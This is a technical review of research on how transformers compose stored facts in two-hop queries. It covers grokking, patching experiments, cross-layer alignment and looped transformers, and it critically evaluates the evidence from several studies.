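Early in training, when the model relies on memorised answers, the state at "wife" might already contain Carol before the upper layers do anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced that state with the one for the same relation from another two-hop query whose answer was not Carol. If the model still produced Carol after a patch, it must have used the state for Bob.

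The drop in performance under Gaussian noise rules out the other risk, that the upper layers don't use the patched position. But noise is a limited control, because a vector unlike any the model normally produces might disrupt the later layers in many ways. The cross-query patching of Ye and colleagues addresses this problem by counting only answers that are correct for the inserted entity. Together, the two experiments show that the upper layers' output depends on which entity the state represents and that, late in training, the answer is mostly the same whichever fact produced the state.

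The order of events matches the clustering scores. Early in training, patches from both I facts and O facts usually failed. Patches from I facts began to work as II accuracy rose, and those from O facts later, as OI accuracy rose.

### What the matching curves can establish

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gradual alignment of entity representations drives generalisation. Two curves that rise together don't establish that, and these two almost have to rise together. When the experimenter replaces the representation of Alice's son with that of Dana's brother, the upper layers receive almost the same input as they would from the ordinary query (Dana, brother, wife). The main difference is that the first position still holds "Alice". A successful patch from an O fact is therefore nearly equivalent to a correct answer to an OI query.

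The beginning of the curve is more informative because about a third of the patches from I facts produce a training query whose answer the model had already memorised. If the memorised answers depended on the state at the first relation, those patches should have worked from the start. The low early success rate suggests that the answers depended on other states, in line with Wang and colleagues' finding that the state at the first relation had little effect on the answer before grokking.

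For the OI test, part of the causal claim follows without further experiment. During the II stage, the model can already get from Bob to Carol when an I fact leads to Bob. If it fails when an O fact leads to him, the cause is almost certainly the state that the O fact produces. It is still unclear what makes the states from I and O facts converge, and whether their cosine similarity is what lets the model succeed.

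Some experiments nearly answer these questions, but each also changes other things. Ye and colleagues varied the share of I facts and found that alignment and OI accuracy both rose at 80% but stayed low at 50% and 30%. Because they kept the ratio of training queries to I facts constant, a smaller share of I facts also meant fewer training queries. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on atomic facts in embedding form, and OI accuracy was about 6%, compared with over 80% under standard training. They attribute this to interference between two forms of training on the same facts, but they don't report whether the patches also stopped working.

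In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained transformers with stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights. Both changes moved the state a fact produces for an entity closer to the state the entity's name produces, and both improved two-hop accuracy. However, only one fact leads to each bridge entity in their data, so the experiment can't show whether states from different facts converge.

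A more direct precedent concerns the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to answer what B is. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) describes a training design that encourages a model to represent a concept consistently, whether it is the subject or the predicted object, and reports high performance on the reversal task. The design requires information about where each concept occurs in the input, which is easy to provide in an artificial world but much harder in ordinary text.

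In the standard test bed, a researcher could make the same kind of intervention on context invariance by adding a term to the training objective that pulls together the layer-5 states for the same entity, without changing the facts or the queries. If OI accuracy then rose much earlier, that would be good evidence that convergence drives generalisation and isn't just a by-product of long training. A term that keeps the states apart would test whether clustering is necessary, as Ye and colleagues propose. If a model still passed the II and OI tests with widely separated states, that would show that the upper layers need only some shared component of those states. In that case, cosine similarity would be the wrong measure of invariance, and entity patching the better one.

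## Why the second step fails on facts learned only in isolation

An ordinary transformer can use an isolated fact for the first step of a two-hop query but not for the second. It learns OI queries such as (Dana, brother, wife) but not IO queries such as (Alice, son, employer). In the IO example, the model can identify Bob as Alice's son and can answer (Bob, employer) correctly, but it can't combine the two steps.

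More training does not appear to help. Wang and colleagues extended one run to 2 million steps, and OO accuracy stayed at zero. Zhang and colleagues trained for 3.5 million steps with larger batches, or about 14 times as many training examples, and accuracy on IO and OO queries was still near chance. Wang and colleagues also varied the ratio of compositions to facts, the number of entities and the model size, but the models still failed the OO test.

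Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between the two hops to the hidden state that (Dana, brother) shares with (Dana, brother, wife). Because of this overlap, training on the isolated fact also trains the first hop. The second hop has no such overlap. When a query reaches Bob through "son", the model has to look up his employer from the hidden state at the "son" position, but training on the isolated fact only taught it to start from Bob's embedding.

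That hidden state doesn't seem to cause the failure. Wang and colleagues found that the layer-5 states encode the bridge entity and the second relation on OO queries just as they do on II queries. The model's success on the OI test is better evidence, because it shows that the later layers can use a state that an O fact produced. The failure therefore seems to occur in layers 6 to 8, where the model looks up second hops.

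### Facts missing from the upper layers

Wang and colleagues argue that the second step fails because the upper layers never store the O facts. The two-step circuit keeps a second copy of a fact only if it occurs as a second hop in training. The lower layers already produce the answer to (Bob, employer), so copying that fact into the upper layers would barely reduce the training error, and weight decay would discourage it.

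This explanation is mainly an inference from what training rewards. Johnston and colleagues' capacity estimates support the idea that transformers store facts twice, but they don't show which facts are missing from which layers.

### When both lookups happen side by side

Wang and colleagues also studied a task that doesn't require facts at two depths, in which the model compares two entities on some attribute. Given (age, Alice, Bob), for example, it must answer "younger", "contemporary" or "older". There are 20,000 atomic facts, one for each pairing of 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, and each attribute has 20 possible values. The model trains on all of these facts, but only 90% of them appear in training comparisons. After grokking, it can also compare two entities when both relevant facts are O facts.

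Causal tracing and the logit lens revealed a circuit with three parts:

1. At the "age" position, the model prepares the three possible answers, which are still there after layer 7.
2. In the first five layers, it looks up Alice's age at the "Alice" position and Bob's age at the "Bob" position.
3. The remaining layers compare the two ages and fetch the matching answer from the "age" position.

The lookups run in parallel. After grokking, the layer-5 state at "Bob" doesn't depend on which entity came before it. Since neither lookup needs the other's result, one copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough, and isolated training already puts O facts there.

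A harder version of the task gives further evidence of a single store. The training data left out the O facts and instead included comparisons between an entity with a known value and one with an unknown value. The model then correctly answered 99.3% of test comparisons between two entities with unknown values. It also gave the correct value for most of these entities when the researchers asked for the value as an atomic fact, so information that the model had learned only through comparisons was available to one-hop queries.

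The contrast with composition fits the storage explanation, but the upper layers also have much less to learn in the comparison task. With 20 possible values, there are only 400 ordered pairs to compare. At 7.2 training comparisons per I fact, training includes about 130,000 comparisons, or more than 300 per pair. Comparing O facts therefore never requires anything new of the upper layers, whereas composition requires them to have a separate entry for each fact. In this respect, comparing two O facts is more like an OI query than an OO query, and ordinary transformers can also learn OI queries. Any explanation that places the fault in the upper layers would therefore predict success on the comparison task too.

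### Upper layers that pass on a finished answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what the upper layers learn from isolated facts. When the model processes (Bob, wife), the lower layers have already produced a state for Carol at the "wife" position, and the upper layers only have to turn this state into the output "Carol". In (Alice, son, wife), the upper layers instead receive Bob and "wife" at separate positions and have to work out Carol. Zhang and colleagues call the first task mapping and the second reasoning. They argue that because the upper layers have been trained only on mapping for an O fact, they apply mapping where reasoning is required.

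One test of this idea asks whether a single matrix $W$ can convert an intermediate state into the final one:

$$h_8(r) \approx W\,h_\ell(r)$$

Here $r$ is the last position in the query, such as "wife", and $\ell$ is the intermediate layer. Zhang and colleagues fitted the matrix on some queries and measured the error and cosine similarity on others. The fit from layer 5 was almost perfect for one-hop queries but much worse for two-hop queries, where it gradually improved when they started from later layers.

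The good fit on one-hop queries supports the claim that the upper layers do little more than convert a finished answer. The poor fit on two-hop queries shows at most that the upper layers do non-linear processing there, and even this is uncertain because the matrix lacks a necessary input. It receives only the state at "wife", and in Wang and colleagues' similar model, that state does not yet depend on "Alice" or "son" after layer 5. No function of that state alone could produce Carol. The fit should therefore be poor on II queries too, although the model answers them correctly, so the test can't identify which facts the upper layers lack. A fairer test would also give the matrix the state at "son".

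Blocking attention gives clearer evidence. In two-hop queries, the last position has to attend to the first relation in layers 6 to 8. Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment on atomic facts by blocking attention from the relation to the entity, such as from "wife" to "Bob". Accuracy dropped significantly when they blocked the lower layers but only slightly when they blocked layers 6 to 8. So by the time the model processes an isolated fact in its upper layers, it no longer needs to attend to "Bob".

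This doesn't show that the upper layers lack the fact. (Bob, wife, Carol) is an I fact, so the upper layers can find Carol from Bob's state when a two-hop query requires it. They would not need to for the one-hop query, because the lower layers have already supplied Carol. The experiment shows that the model retrieves isolated facts in its lower layers, which creates no training pressure to store them in the upper layers as well.

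### Training the upper layers directly

If the fault lies in the upper layers, training those layers on the O facts should fix it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their model after the 3.5 million steps of standard training. They repeated the following procedure for several rounds:

1. Continue standard training for a while so that the model keeps its existing abilities.
2. Run the II training queries and collect layer-5 states for all the entities, taken from the first relation's position, and for all the relations, taken from the second relation's position.
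3. For each O fact, such as (Bob, employer, Acme), feed the states for Bob and "employer" into layer 6, and train layers 6 to 8 to output "Acme".

The additional training took 7,750 steps, about 0.2% of the 3.5 million in the standard run, and included no two-hop queries with O facts. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy improved substantially on both the IO and OO tests. Standard training had not improved accuracy on these tests, so this is good causal evidence that the second-hop lookup was at fault.

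However, the procedure covered every O fact. When the model later processes (Alice, son, employer), its upper layers receive almost the same input they were trained on, a state for Bob and a state for "employer". The result shows that the model can use a fact in the second hop after its upper layers have learned it, but not that the model has learned to compose isolated facts in general.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the upper layers on embeddings instead of hidden states. In one variant, after each pass through the training data, they fed the embeddings for all the atomic facts into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to answer. In another, they removed the atomic facts from standard training and taught them to the lower and upper halves separately.

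| Training | OI accuracy | IO accuracy | OO accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Over 80% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Standard, with extra training of the upper half on embeddings | About 6% | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| Separate training of each half on embeddings | 25% | High | 15% |

The IO results show that an ordinary transformer can overcome the second-hop failure without sharing weights between its two halves. OO accuracy remained low because an OO query also requires the first hop to produce a usable state from an O fact, and the low OI scores show that the models often failed to do this. Since a failure in either hop can lower the OO score, only the IO test isolates the second hop.

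### One defect or two

Both explanations assume that the first hop produces a usable state for Bob, that the lower layers resolve isolated facts, and that the upper layers can't access what the lower layers store. Wang and colleagues argue that the missing piece is the stored link from Bob and "employer" to Acme, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that it is the ability to reason from hidden states.

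Taken literally, the mapping explanation is too broad. The same upper layers reason from hidden states whenever the model answers an II or OI query. They can use Bob's state to find his wife and the state for "employer" to find where other people work, but they can't combine these two states. Ye and colleagues' exposure finding also suggests that the problem is specific to each fact, because the second hop fails when it needs a fact that never appeared in that position during training, while other second hops succeed.

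A narrower version of the mapping explanation is that the upper layers haven't learned to get from Bob and "employer" to Acme, but this is hard to distinguish from their not having stored the fact. On this reading, the two explanations describe the same defect, and the mapping explanation adds that isolated training doesn't put the fact in the upper layers because the lower layers have already supplied the answer.

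The explanations may still predict different errors. If the upper layers process the query as though the answer had already arrived, they should tend to output whatever the last position contains, which after layer 5 is mainly the relation "employer". If they perform a lookup but lack the right entry, the wrong answers should more often be other entities, such as Bob's wife or somebody else's employer. A breakdown of the errors could therefore distinguish the explanations, which accuracy figures can't do.

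The success of looped transformers also leaves the cause of the failure unclear. Kohli and colleagues attribute this success to weight sharing, but applying the same layers twice gives the second hop access to both the stored facts and a lookup trained on them.

### Installing facts or teaching a format

The continued training could have helped either by adding the missing facts to the upper layers one by one or by teaching those layers a new input format that let them use facts stored elsewhere. The format explanation seems unlikely, because the upper layers could already use I facts in this format.

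It would also require a way for "Acme" to reach the upper layers from the lower ones. Bob's hidden state may already contain the answers to questions about him, like the packed embeddings in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction. The upper layers would then only have to learn to pick out the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that entities with more answers in common have more similar states, but this is only weak evidence that the states contain the answers.

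Venuto and Venuto came closest to testing the question in their small world, when they put all the I facts but only some of the O facts in the second-hop format. If the model had lacked only the format, it could have learned it from these examples and should then have done better on the remaining O facts too. The model succeeded only partly, which suggests that it had to learn each fact in this position.

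The new format still mattered, because the model failed when only the O facts appeared in it. Perhaps the easiest way to answer the I facts in that format was to use the copies already in the upper layers, and this led the model to store the O facts there too. This is a guess, since Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy. The result in their full-size world is harder to explain, because partial exposure there produced no success on the OO test, although they note that longer training might have changed this.

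An experiment on a pretrained model suggests that storing a fact at the right depth isn't enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned the 32-layer Llama 3 8B on 693 invented chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. The first stage trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, the second trained only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and the third trained the whole model on two-hop questions about 450 of the chains. The paper then repeated all three stages. On the other 243 chains, the model's direct answers were still near chance.

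The researchers point out that if facts ended up at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order. If the wrong order were the only problem, accuracy would be around 50%, far higher than the models achieved even without this intervention.

The difference from Zhang and colleagues' continued training may lie in the input. Llama's middle layers learned each birthplace from a question that named the spouse, whereas in a two-hop question they must start from a state produced by the first hop. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposes such a mismatch. A theorem in *Feature Resemblance* (2026) shows that it can occur in a simplified model. The model learns both sets of facts but can't compose them because its representations of the first hop's output and the second hop's input remain nearly at right angles.

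The Llama result has other possible causes. Training in stages also reduced accuracy on the single facts, and each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop fact, so the training may have done too little to favor learning composition. Still, the experiments together suggest that an ordinary transformer needs a copy of the fact in its upper layers and that those layers must be able to retrieve it using the kind of state that the first hop produces.

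A small change to Zhang and colleagues' procedure would show whether the continued training adds individual facts to the upper layers or teaches those layers a more general way to use facts stored lower down. A researcher could train the upper layers on 1,000 of the 2,000 O facts, then compare accuracy on the IO queries that depend on those facts with accuracy on the roughly 19,000 that depend on the rest. If the first group improved while the second stayed near chance, the training would be adding individual facts. If both groups improved, the upper layers would have learned the more general method. The first result seems more likely, because the facts in the test bed are random and other people's employers therefore give no information about where Bob works.

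## Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer makes each stored fact available for both hops by feeding the output of a block of layers, $f$, back into the same block:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f\big(h^{(r)}\big), \qquad r = 0, 1, \dots, R-1$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ holds the token embeddings, $R$ is the number of passes through the block, and the output layer computes the answer from $h^{(R)}$. A four-layer block with two passes is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer transformer but has half as many layer parameters. The model generates no text between passes, so its reasoning is still implicit.

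Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found that a block of $k$ layers looped $L$ times nearly matched an ordinary transformer of $kL$ layers on synthetic tasks such as addition. Two-hop queries need both enough depth and a particular stored fact for the second step.

Take the IO query (Alice, son, employer), where the model has seen (Bob, employer, Acme) only in isolation. With two passes, the computation should go like this:

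1. In the first pass, the block looks up Alice's son and leaves a state for Bob at the "son" position. At the "employer" position, it keeps the relation for later.
2. In the second pass, the "employer" position attends to "son" and finds Bob there. The same block answers the one-hop query (Bob, employer), so it already stores the fact it needs and can output "Acme".

The second step works only if the block can process its own states for Bob and "employer" the same way it processes their embeddings. One-hop queries also go through both passes, so the block has to keep a finished answer unchanged in the second pass. The shared layers therefore do both what Zhang and colleagues call mapping and what they call reasoning.

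Fu and colleagues found this division of labour in their two-pass model. After the first pass, its prediction was correct for every atomic fact but for only 8.8% of the two-hop training queries. After the second pass, it was correct for all of them.

### Composing isolated facts

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested weight sharing by giving layers 5 to 8 the same parameters as layers 1 to 4. They trained this model on 12.6 compositions per I fact. It learned to answer OO queries, which their ordinary transformer never did, but much more slowly than it learned to answer II queries. They plot its OO accuracy but don't state a final value.

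Kohli and colleagues trained a four-layer block with 1, 2, 4 or 8 passes in the standard test bed. With one pass, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed the OO test completely. With two passes, it took about 7,000 epochs (complete runs through the training data) to converge on that test, and with four it took about 2,000. An epoch with four passes takes twice as much computation as one with two, so the four-pass model still needed over 40% less computation overall. It isn't obvious why extra passes help with a query that needs only two lookups, but they may give the block more than one chance to complete each lookup.

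The four-pass model first fitted its training data, then learned the II queries, and learned the OO queries only after II accuracy was nearly perfect. Kohli and colleagues put the last stage at around 10,000 epochs but also say the model converged in 2,000, so these timings are rough. They tested O facts only with OO queries, so their results can't show whether the model learned OI or IO queries earlier.

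They also trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which matches the two-pass model in depth and computation and has twice as many layer parameters. It never answered OO queries, so neither depth nor parameter count explains the looped model's success.

In a patching experiment on the first hop, reported in their appendix, Kohli and colleagues corrupted "Alice, son" in the input, restored the original state at the "son" position after a chosen layer, and measured how far the prediction of the answer recovered. In the looped model, the states at all layers of the first pass affected the answer to OO queries, so the answer depends on what the first pass leaves at "son". It is only an inference from the architecture that the second pass then uses the same stored fact as a one-hop query.

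In the ordinary transformer, the bridge entity became decodable around layer 5 on II queries but only from layer 7 on OO queries. Kohli and colleagues suggest that the first hop finishes too late for the second to use its result. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary transformers also fail on IO queries, where the first hop is a well-practised I fact. The layer 7 result also differs from Wang and colleagues' finding that the bridge is present after layer 5 on OO queries. Training length may explain the difference, since Ye and colleagues found that states from O facts needed more training to become decodable.

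However, looping seems to affect how early a model retrieves facts. Massoli and colleagues measured how early in the network a probe could read facts about invented people. Looped models reached half of their final score at 23% to 65% of their depth, compared with 81% to 88% for ordinary transformers of the same width and total depth. Earlier retrieval leaves more layers for a second hop, which may be an advantage separate from access to the stored fact.

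### Results on artificial and real facts

Zhang and colleagues tied the weights of the lower and upper halves of their eight-layer model, which is equivalent to running a four-layer block twice. They trained it for 1.2 million steps, about a third as many as they used for their ordinary transformer. They also tried a Llama-like architecture and a set of real facts in natural language. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the product of the OI and IO scores, which is roughly what OO accuracy would be if O facts failed independently in the two hops.

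| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO | OI × IO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-style, artificial facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 | 94 |
| Llama-style, artificial facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 | 82 |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 | 73 |

OO accuracy is below the product in every row, by 28 percentage points in one. So accuracy on O facts used together is lower than their separate results would suggest, even though the block stores all of them and applies them in both passes.

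One possible reason is that an O fact produces a slightly inaccurate state for Bob. The lookup of Bob's wife may still work from this state, because the model was trained to do that lookup from hidden states, whereas it was trained to look up Bob's employer only from his embedding. If so, alignment limits OO accuracy even when storage doesn't. This remains a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure alignment for states that O facts produce.

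Zhang and colleagues report lower scores elsewhere in the paper for the model with shared weights, 80% on OI and 60% on OO. They don't explain why these differ from the 97% and 84% above, but the number of layers may be the reason, because looped models with more layers did better. The smallest model, with two layers applied twice, reached only about 10% on OO. They attribute this to limited capacity, but it seems unlikely that the model lacked room for the facts. Two layers of this width have about 14 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could store the 40,000 atomic facts more than 60 times over. Two layers may instead be too few to finish a lookup in one pass.

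The real facts come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real entities. Most such collections have too few two-hop chains per fact for grokking, so Zhang and colleagues took the 100 best-connected people and everything directly linked to them. This gave 14,995 entities and 16,184 facts, barely more than one fact per entity. After filtering, over 147,000 candidate chains of I facts still remained, most of which must pass through a few very well-connected entities. The test is therefore probably weak evidence about bridge entities that rarely appear in compositions.

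The filtering also limits shortcuts. For any pair of relations, no answer accounts for more than 20% of the chains, so guessing from the relations alone can't explain OO scores of 62% and 66%. A model could still use other associations, such as answering a question about the nationality of someone's spouse with that person's own nationality, which would often be correct. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary transformer trained on the same real facts, so it is unclear how much of the OO accuracy is due to looping.

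### What the alignment figures measure

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by cross-layer alignment. In their view, shared weights force the model to put its intermediate states in the same format as its inputs. To check this, they compared two-hop queries with the one-hop queries for their second facts. For (Alice, son, wife), for example, they compared the state at "son" with Bob's state in (Bob, wife), and the state at the final "wife" with the one at "wife" in the one-hop query. They took cosine similarities at two points:

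| States compared | Ordinary | Looped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge entity after layer 4, and its embedding | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Second relation after layer 4, and its embedding | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Bridge entity after layer 5, and after layer 1 in the one-hop query | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Second relation after layer 5, and after layer 1 in the one-hop query | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The largest change, from about 0 to 0.81, is also the hardest to interpret because layers 1 and 5 are the same function in the looped model. If the state entering layer 5 were exactly Bob's embedding, the two layers' outputs would match except for the effects of position and earlier tokens. Shared weights don't guarantee that input, so the rise in similarity before layer 5, from 0.35 to 0.68, is clearer evidence of the alignment the model has learned.

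The further increase from 0.68 to 0.81 may come partly from the layer itself. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input. If it adds some of the same vector to every state, all states become more alike. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have similarity $c$, and the layer adds to both a vector of length $a$ at right angles to them. Their new similarity is

$$c' = \frac{c + a^2}{1 + a^2}$$

An addition of length 0.85 would raise the bridge entity's similarity from 0.68 to 0.81, and an addition of length 1.9 would raise the relation's similarity from 0.31 to 0.85. Neither increase would reflect information about Bob or "wife".

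Comparing different entities, such as Bob after layer 5 with Carol after layer 1, would reveal a shared component of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues describe only averages over matching pairs. They found near-zero similarity between different entities in a separate analysis, but it compared states within layer 5 and did not examine the looped model.

A model's states can also become more similar from one pass to the next for reasons unrelated to looking up facts. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped language models the state after each layer of the block settles to its own fixed point as the block is repeated. Two passes leave little time for this, so it probably isn't the main cause of Zhang and colleagues' figures. Still, similarity between passes alone isn't evidence that a model is reusing facts.

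The relation's similarity to its embedding fell from 0.41 to 0.31, against the general trend. In a one-hop query, the first pass should turn "wife" into an answer, but in a two-hop query it has to keep the relation for later. The state at "wife" may therefore contain traces of a premature lookup. The second pass can still use this state, since II accuracy is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues found similar alignment on IO queries. At the "son" position, this adds little to the result for II queries, because the state there can't depend on the relation that follows, and in both cases an I fact has produced Bob. OI and OO queries would have been more informative.

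In the ordinary transformer, layer 5 can represent Bob well even if the similarity is near 0, because layers 6 to 8 have learned to use whatever layer 5 produces. For example, if every entity's state after layer 5 were the same rotation of its state after layer 1, the similarity could be 0 even though both states held the same information. A researcher could test for this by fitting a rotation on half of the entities and checking it on the rest.

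Even a perfect fit wouldn't let the ordinary model reuse the facts in its lower layers, because its upper layers have different weights. Raw cosine similarity is more relevant in the looped model, where the same layers read both the state and the embeddings, and nothing in between converts one format to the other. Comparing the two models' numbers is therefore less informative than it appears, because alignment with layer 1 helps only the looped model.

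### Chains longer than those in training

If a looped model has learned a repeatable lookup step, more passes should let it follow longer chains. Kohli and colleagues tested this in a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations. All its facts were available for training compositions, so the experiment tests longer chains, not isolated facts.

Kohli and colleagues first had to remove a shortcut from their dataset. In an earlier version, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops appeared to handle 80, but patching a 60-hop query showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. When a relation can lead several entities to the same tail, each hop leaves fewer possible answers, until the last few relations almost determine the result. The team therefore made every relation a permutation, in which no two entities share a tail.

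The training curriculum began with atomic facts and two-hop queries. Three-hop queries were added once the model reached 95% accuracy on held-out two-hop queries. Longer queries were added by the same rule, one length at a time, and training stopped when the model could no longer reach the threshold.

Some models used a fixed number of passes, while others used a number between 2 and 8, drawn at random for each training batch. The table gives chain lengths in hops. In the last column, all the models had trained on chains of up to 12 hops.

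| Passes in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain solved with extra passes | Longest chain solved after 12-hop training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| Sampled, 2 to 8 | 22 | More than 24 | 19 |

None of the models did well on longer chains when run with the same number of passes as in training. Extra passes helped only the models trained with more than four. Ordinary transformers of 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same depth and didn't generalise to longer ones.

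Sampling the number of passes mainly helped the model learn longer chains during training. After the same 12-hop training, the model with sampled passes did no better than the one with eight fixed passes. Massoli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared three training runs with sampled passes to three with six fixed passes, all at the 13-hop stage. The models with sampled passes reached 80% accuracy at most one pass earlier on chains of 2 to 6 hops, and up to one pass later on chains of 11 to 13.

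The learning curve suggests that the model acquires a general procedure. The model with sampled passes needed over 1.3 million steps to master four hops, but very few more steps to reach 19 hops. A model that had reached 20 hops could exceed 90% on 21-hop queries after as few as 50 steps of training on those queries alone. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports causal support from a three-layer looped model. The researchers took an entity's state from early in a chain, applied a fixed adjustment and inserted it at hop positions beyond those in training. The model could still use it to find the next entity. Massoli and colleagues also showed, by patching Kohli and colleagues' models, that the intermediate entities affect the answer.

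A model with six passes learned 13-hop chains, so it must cover about two hops per pass. Because the four layers of the block have separate weights, the model must either retrieve facts at more than one layer, which is duplicated storage on a smaller scale, or combine some relations before applying them to an entity. The model would have had room for duplicates, since this world has only 2,000 facts.

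Too many passes also make the answers worse, an effect Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor grew with extra passes, peaked and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The gap shrank more slowly in models trained with sampled passes, but extra passes stopped helping them too after about 15. Supplying the original input again at every pass, a remedy from earlier work, didn't solve the problem. Stopping the loop once the output was both stable and confident gave better results than checking only for stability.

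If the block left a finished answer unchanged, extra passes would do no harm. Overthinking therefore suggests that each pass changes the state slightly and that the errors build up.

These results also depend on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set certain weights to zero so that the block initially passes its input through unchanged. With the usual random values, one of five runs of the same five-pass model gained nothing from extra passes, another gained and remained stable, and the other three gained to varying degrees but then deteriorated. Weight sharing makes it possible to repeat a lookup, but training doesn't reliably produce a model that does so stably.

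### Facts learned after grokking

Models in the standard test bed train on every atomic fact from the start. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model with shared weights can also compose facts it learns after grokking. They trained the model on 18 compositions per I fact, and its accuracy on OO queries stabilised after about 1 million steps. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 new atomic facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the two-hop queries the old facts support.

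The model could immediately use a new fact in the first hop. When the new fact was needed in the second hop, the model still recovered the correct bridge entity but couldn't complete the query, even though the fact was in weights that the model applies on every pass. He and colleagues found that completing these queries would require either another long period of training or much more data on the new facts and their compositions.

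This counts against the idea that shared storage is enough. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to look up the new fact from Bob's embedding, and the state for Bob after the first hop was too different to trigger the same lookup. Longer training might then help by making the lookup work from both the embedding and the later state.

The original stage did not require long training. He and colleagues included each O fact in training compositions once as the first hop and once as the second, each time paired with an I fact. The model then composed pairs of O facts within 300,000 steps, and afterward handled new facts just as the grokked model had.

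When He and colleagues added O facts only as second hops, OO accuracy again rose late in training, but they didn't find the bridge entity in the middle layers with the logit lens. They call this fake grokking and conclude that such a model doesn't reason through the bridge entity.

That conclusion is doubtful because the facts are random and the test queries are new, so the model can't answer reliably without identifying Bob in some form. It may use a form that the output layer can't decode, as Ye and colleagues' model did when trained without the I facts. This would also explain why these models couldn't compose the new facts, even in the first hop. Training on a new one-hop fact produces a state that decodes as Bob, which may be the wrong format for the model's second hop.

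### Shared storage and shared format

Weight sharing makes every fact available on every pass. It also encourages the model to use one format for entities, because the same layers take both embeddings and their own output as input. Either or both of these effects could explain why looped transformers succeed on OO queries, and the earlier retrieval that Massoli and colleagues found could also contribute.

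Zhang and colleagues came close to separating the two when they trained an ordinary transformer's upper layers on the embeddings of all the facts. OO accuracy stayed far below the roughly 60% they report for shared weights. This seems to show that storage isn't enough, but OI accuracy was also low, and that alone would keep OO accuracy low however much storage matters.

Access to the second fact is necessary, since no alignment can help layers retrieve a fact they don't store. But *Feature Resemblance* proves that access isn't sufficient in its simplified model. There, composition succeeds only with additional training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, which align the output of the first hop with the input of the second.

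Fu and colleagues' results with a looped transformer support the same conclusion. The model applies the same weights in both passes, but it answered only 8.3% of the queries in their out-of-distribution test correctly. Fu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the poor match between the model's state for the bridge entity and that entity's embedding.

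## Matching the bridge entity to the input the next step expects

To test whether the form of the bridge entity's state causes the failure, Fu and colleagues changed only that state in a trained model. Their training set has 5,000 facts from each of their two separate worlds, here called A and B, and 10,000 two-hop queries from world A only. World-B queries are therefore an especially strict kind of OO query.

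The two-pass looped model answered 71.1% of the unseen world-A queries but only 8.3% of the world-B queries. In both worlds, the output layer could decode the bridge entity from the first-pass state with near certainty, but the state's cosine similarity to the entity's embedding was low (0.33 in world A and 0.27 in world B).

### Changing the state without retraining

For the query (Alice, son, wife), the intervention works like this:

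1. Run the first pass, then use the output layer to find the most probable token at the "son" position. This is nearly always the correct entity, Bob.
2. Mix Bob's embedding into the state at that position.
3. Run the second pass as usual and read the answer.

The mixing rule is

$$h \leftarrow (1-a)\,h + a\,\mathrm{Norm}(W[b])$$

where $h$ is the state, $W[b]$ is the embedding of the decoded entity, Norm rescales it, and $a$ sets the strength between 0 and 1. At $a = 0$ the model is unchanged. At $a = 0.1$, accuracy on world-B queries rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy in both worlds approached 100%.

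The intervention changes the bridge entity's form without adding information about the query, because the inserted entity comes from the model's own state. It also leaves the "wife" position unchanged, although the relation could have been a second obstacle. In the looped model of Zhang and colleagues, the relation's state resembled its embedding even less than the bridge entity's state resembled its own. But in Fu and colleagues' model, the second pass can evidently use the relation in the form the first pass produces.

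### Why a decodable state can be a poor input

The output layer only ranks tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of the state with that token's embedding, and softmax turns a moderate lead into near certainty. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and a state has length 50, and its cosine similarity is 0.3 with Bob's embedding and 0 with all the others. Bob's score is 15 and every other score is 0, so Bob gets a probability above 99.9% even in a vocabulary of 1,050 tokens.

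The second pass takes the whole vector as input. A cosine similarity of 0.27 means only 7% of the state's squared length lies along Bob's embedding. The other 93% is absent when Bob enters the block as an ordinary token, and it can disturb the lookup without changing which token ranks first.

Training can teach the block to handle such states, and it partly did in world A, where 10,000 queries trained the second pass on them. In world B, it had only looked up facts from embeddings. This would explain why the accuracies differ so much even though the cosines, 0.33 and 0.27, are similar.

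A small calculation supports this reading. If the state and the normalised embedding have equal lengths, mixing changes a cosine similarity of $c$ to

$$c' = \frac{(1-a)c + a}{\sqrt{(1-a)^2 + a^2 + 2a(1-a)c}}$$

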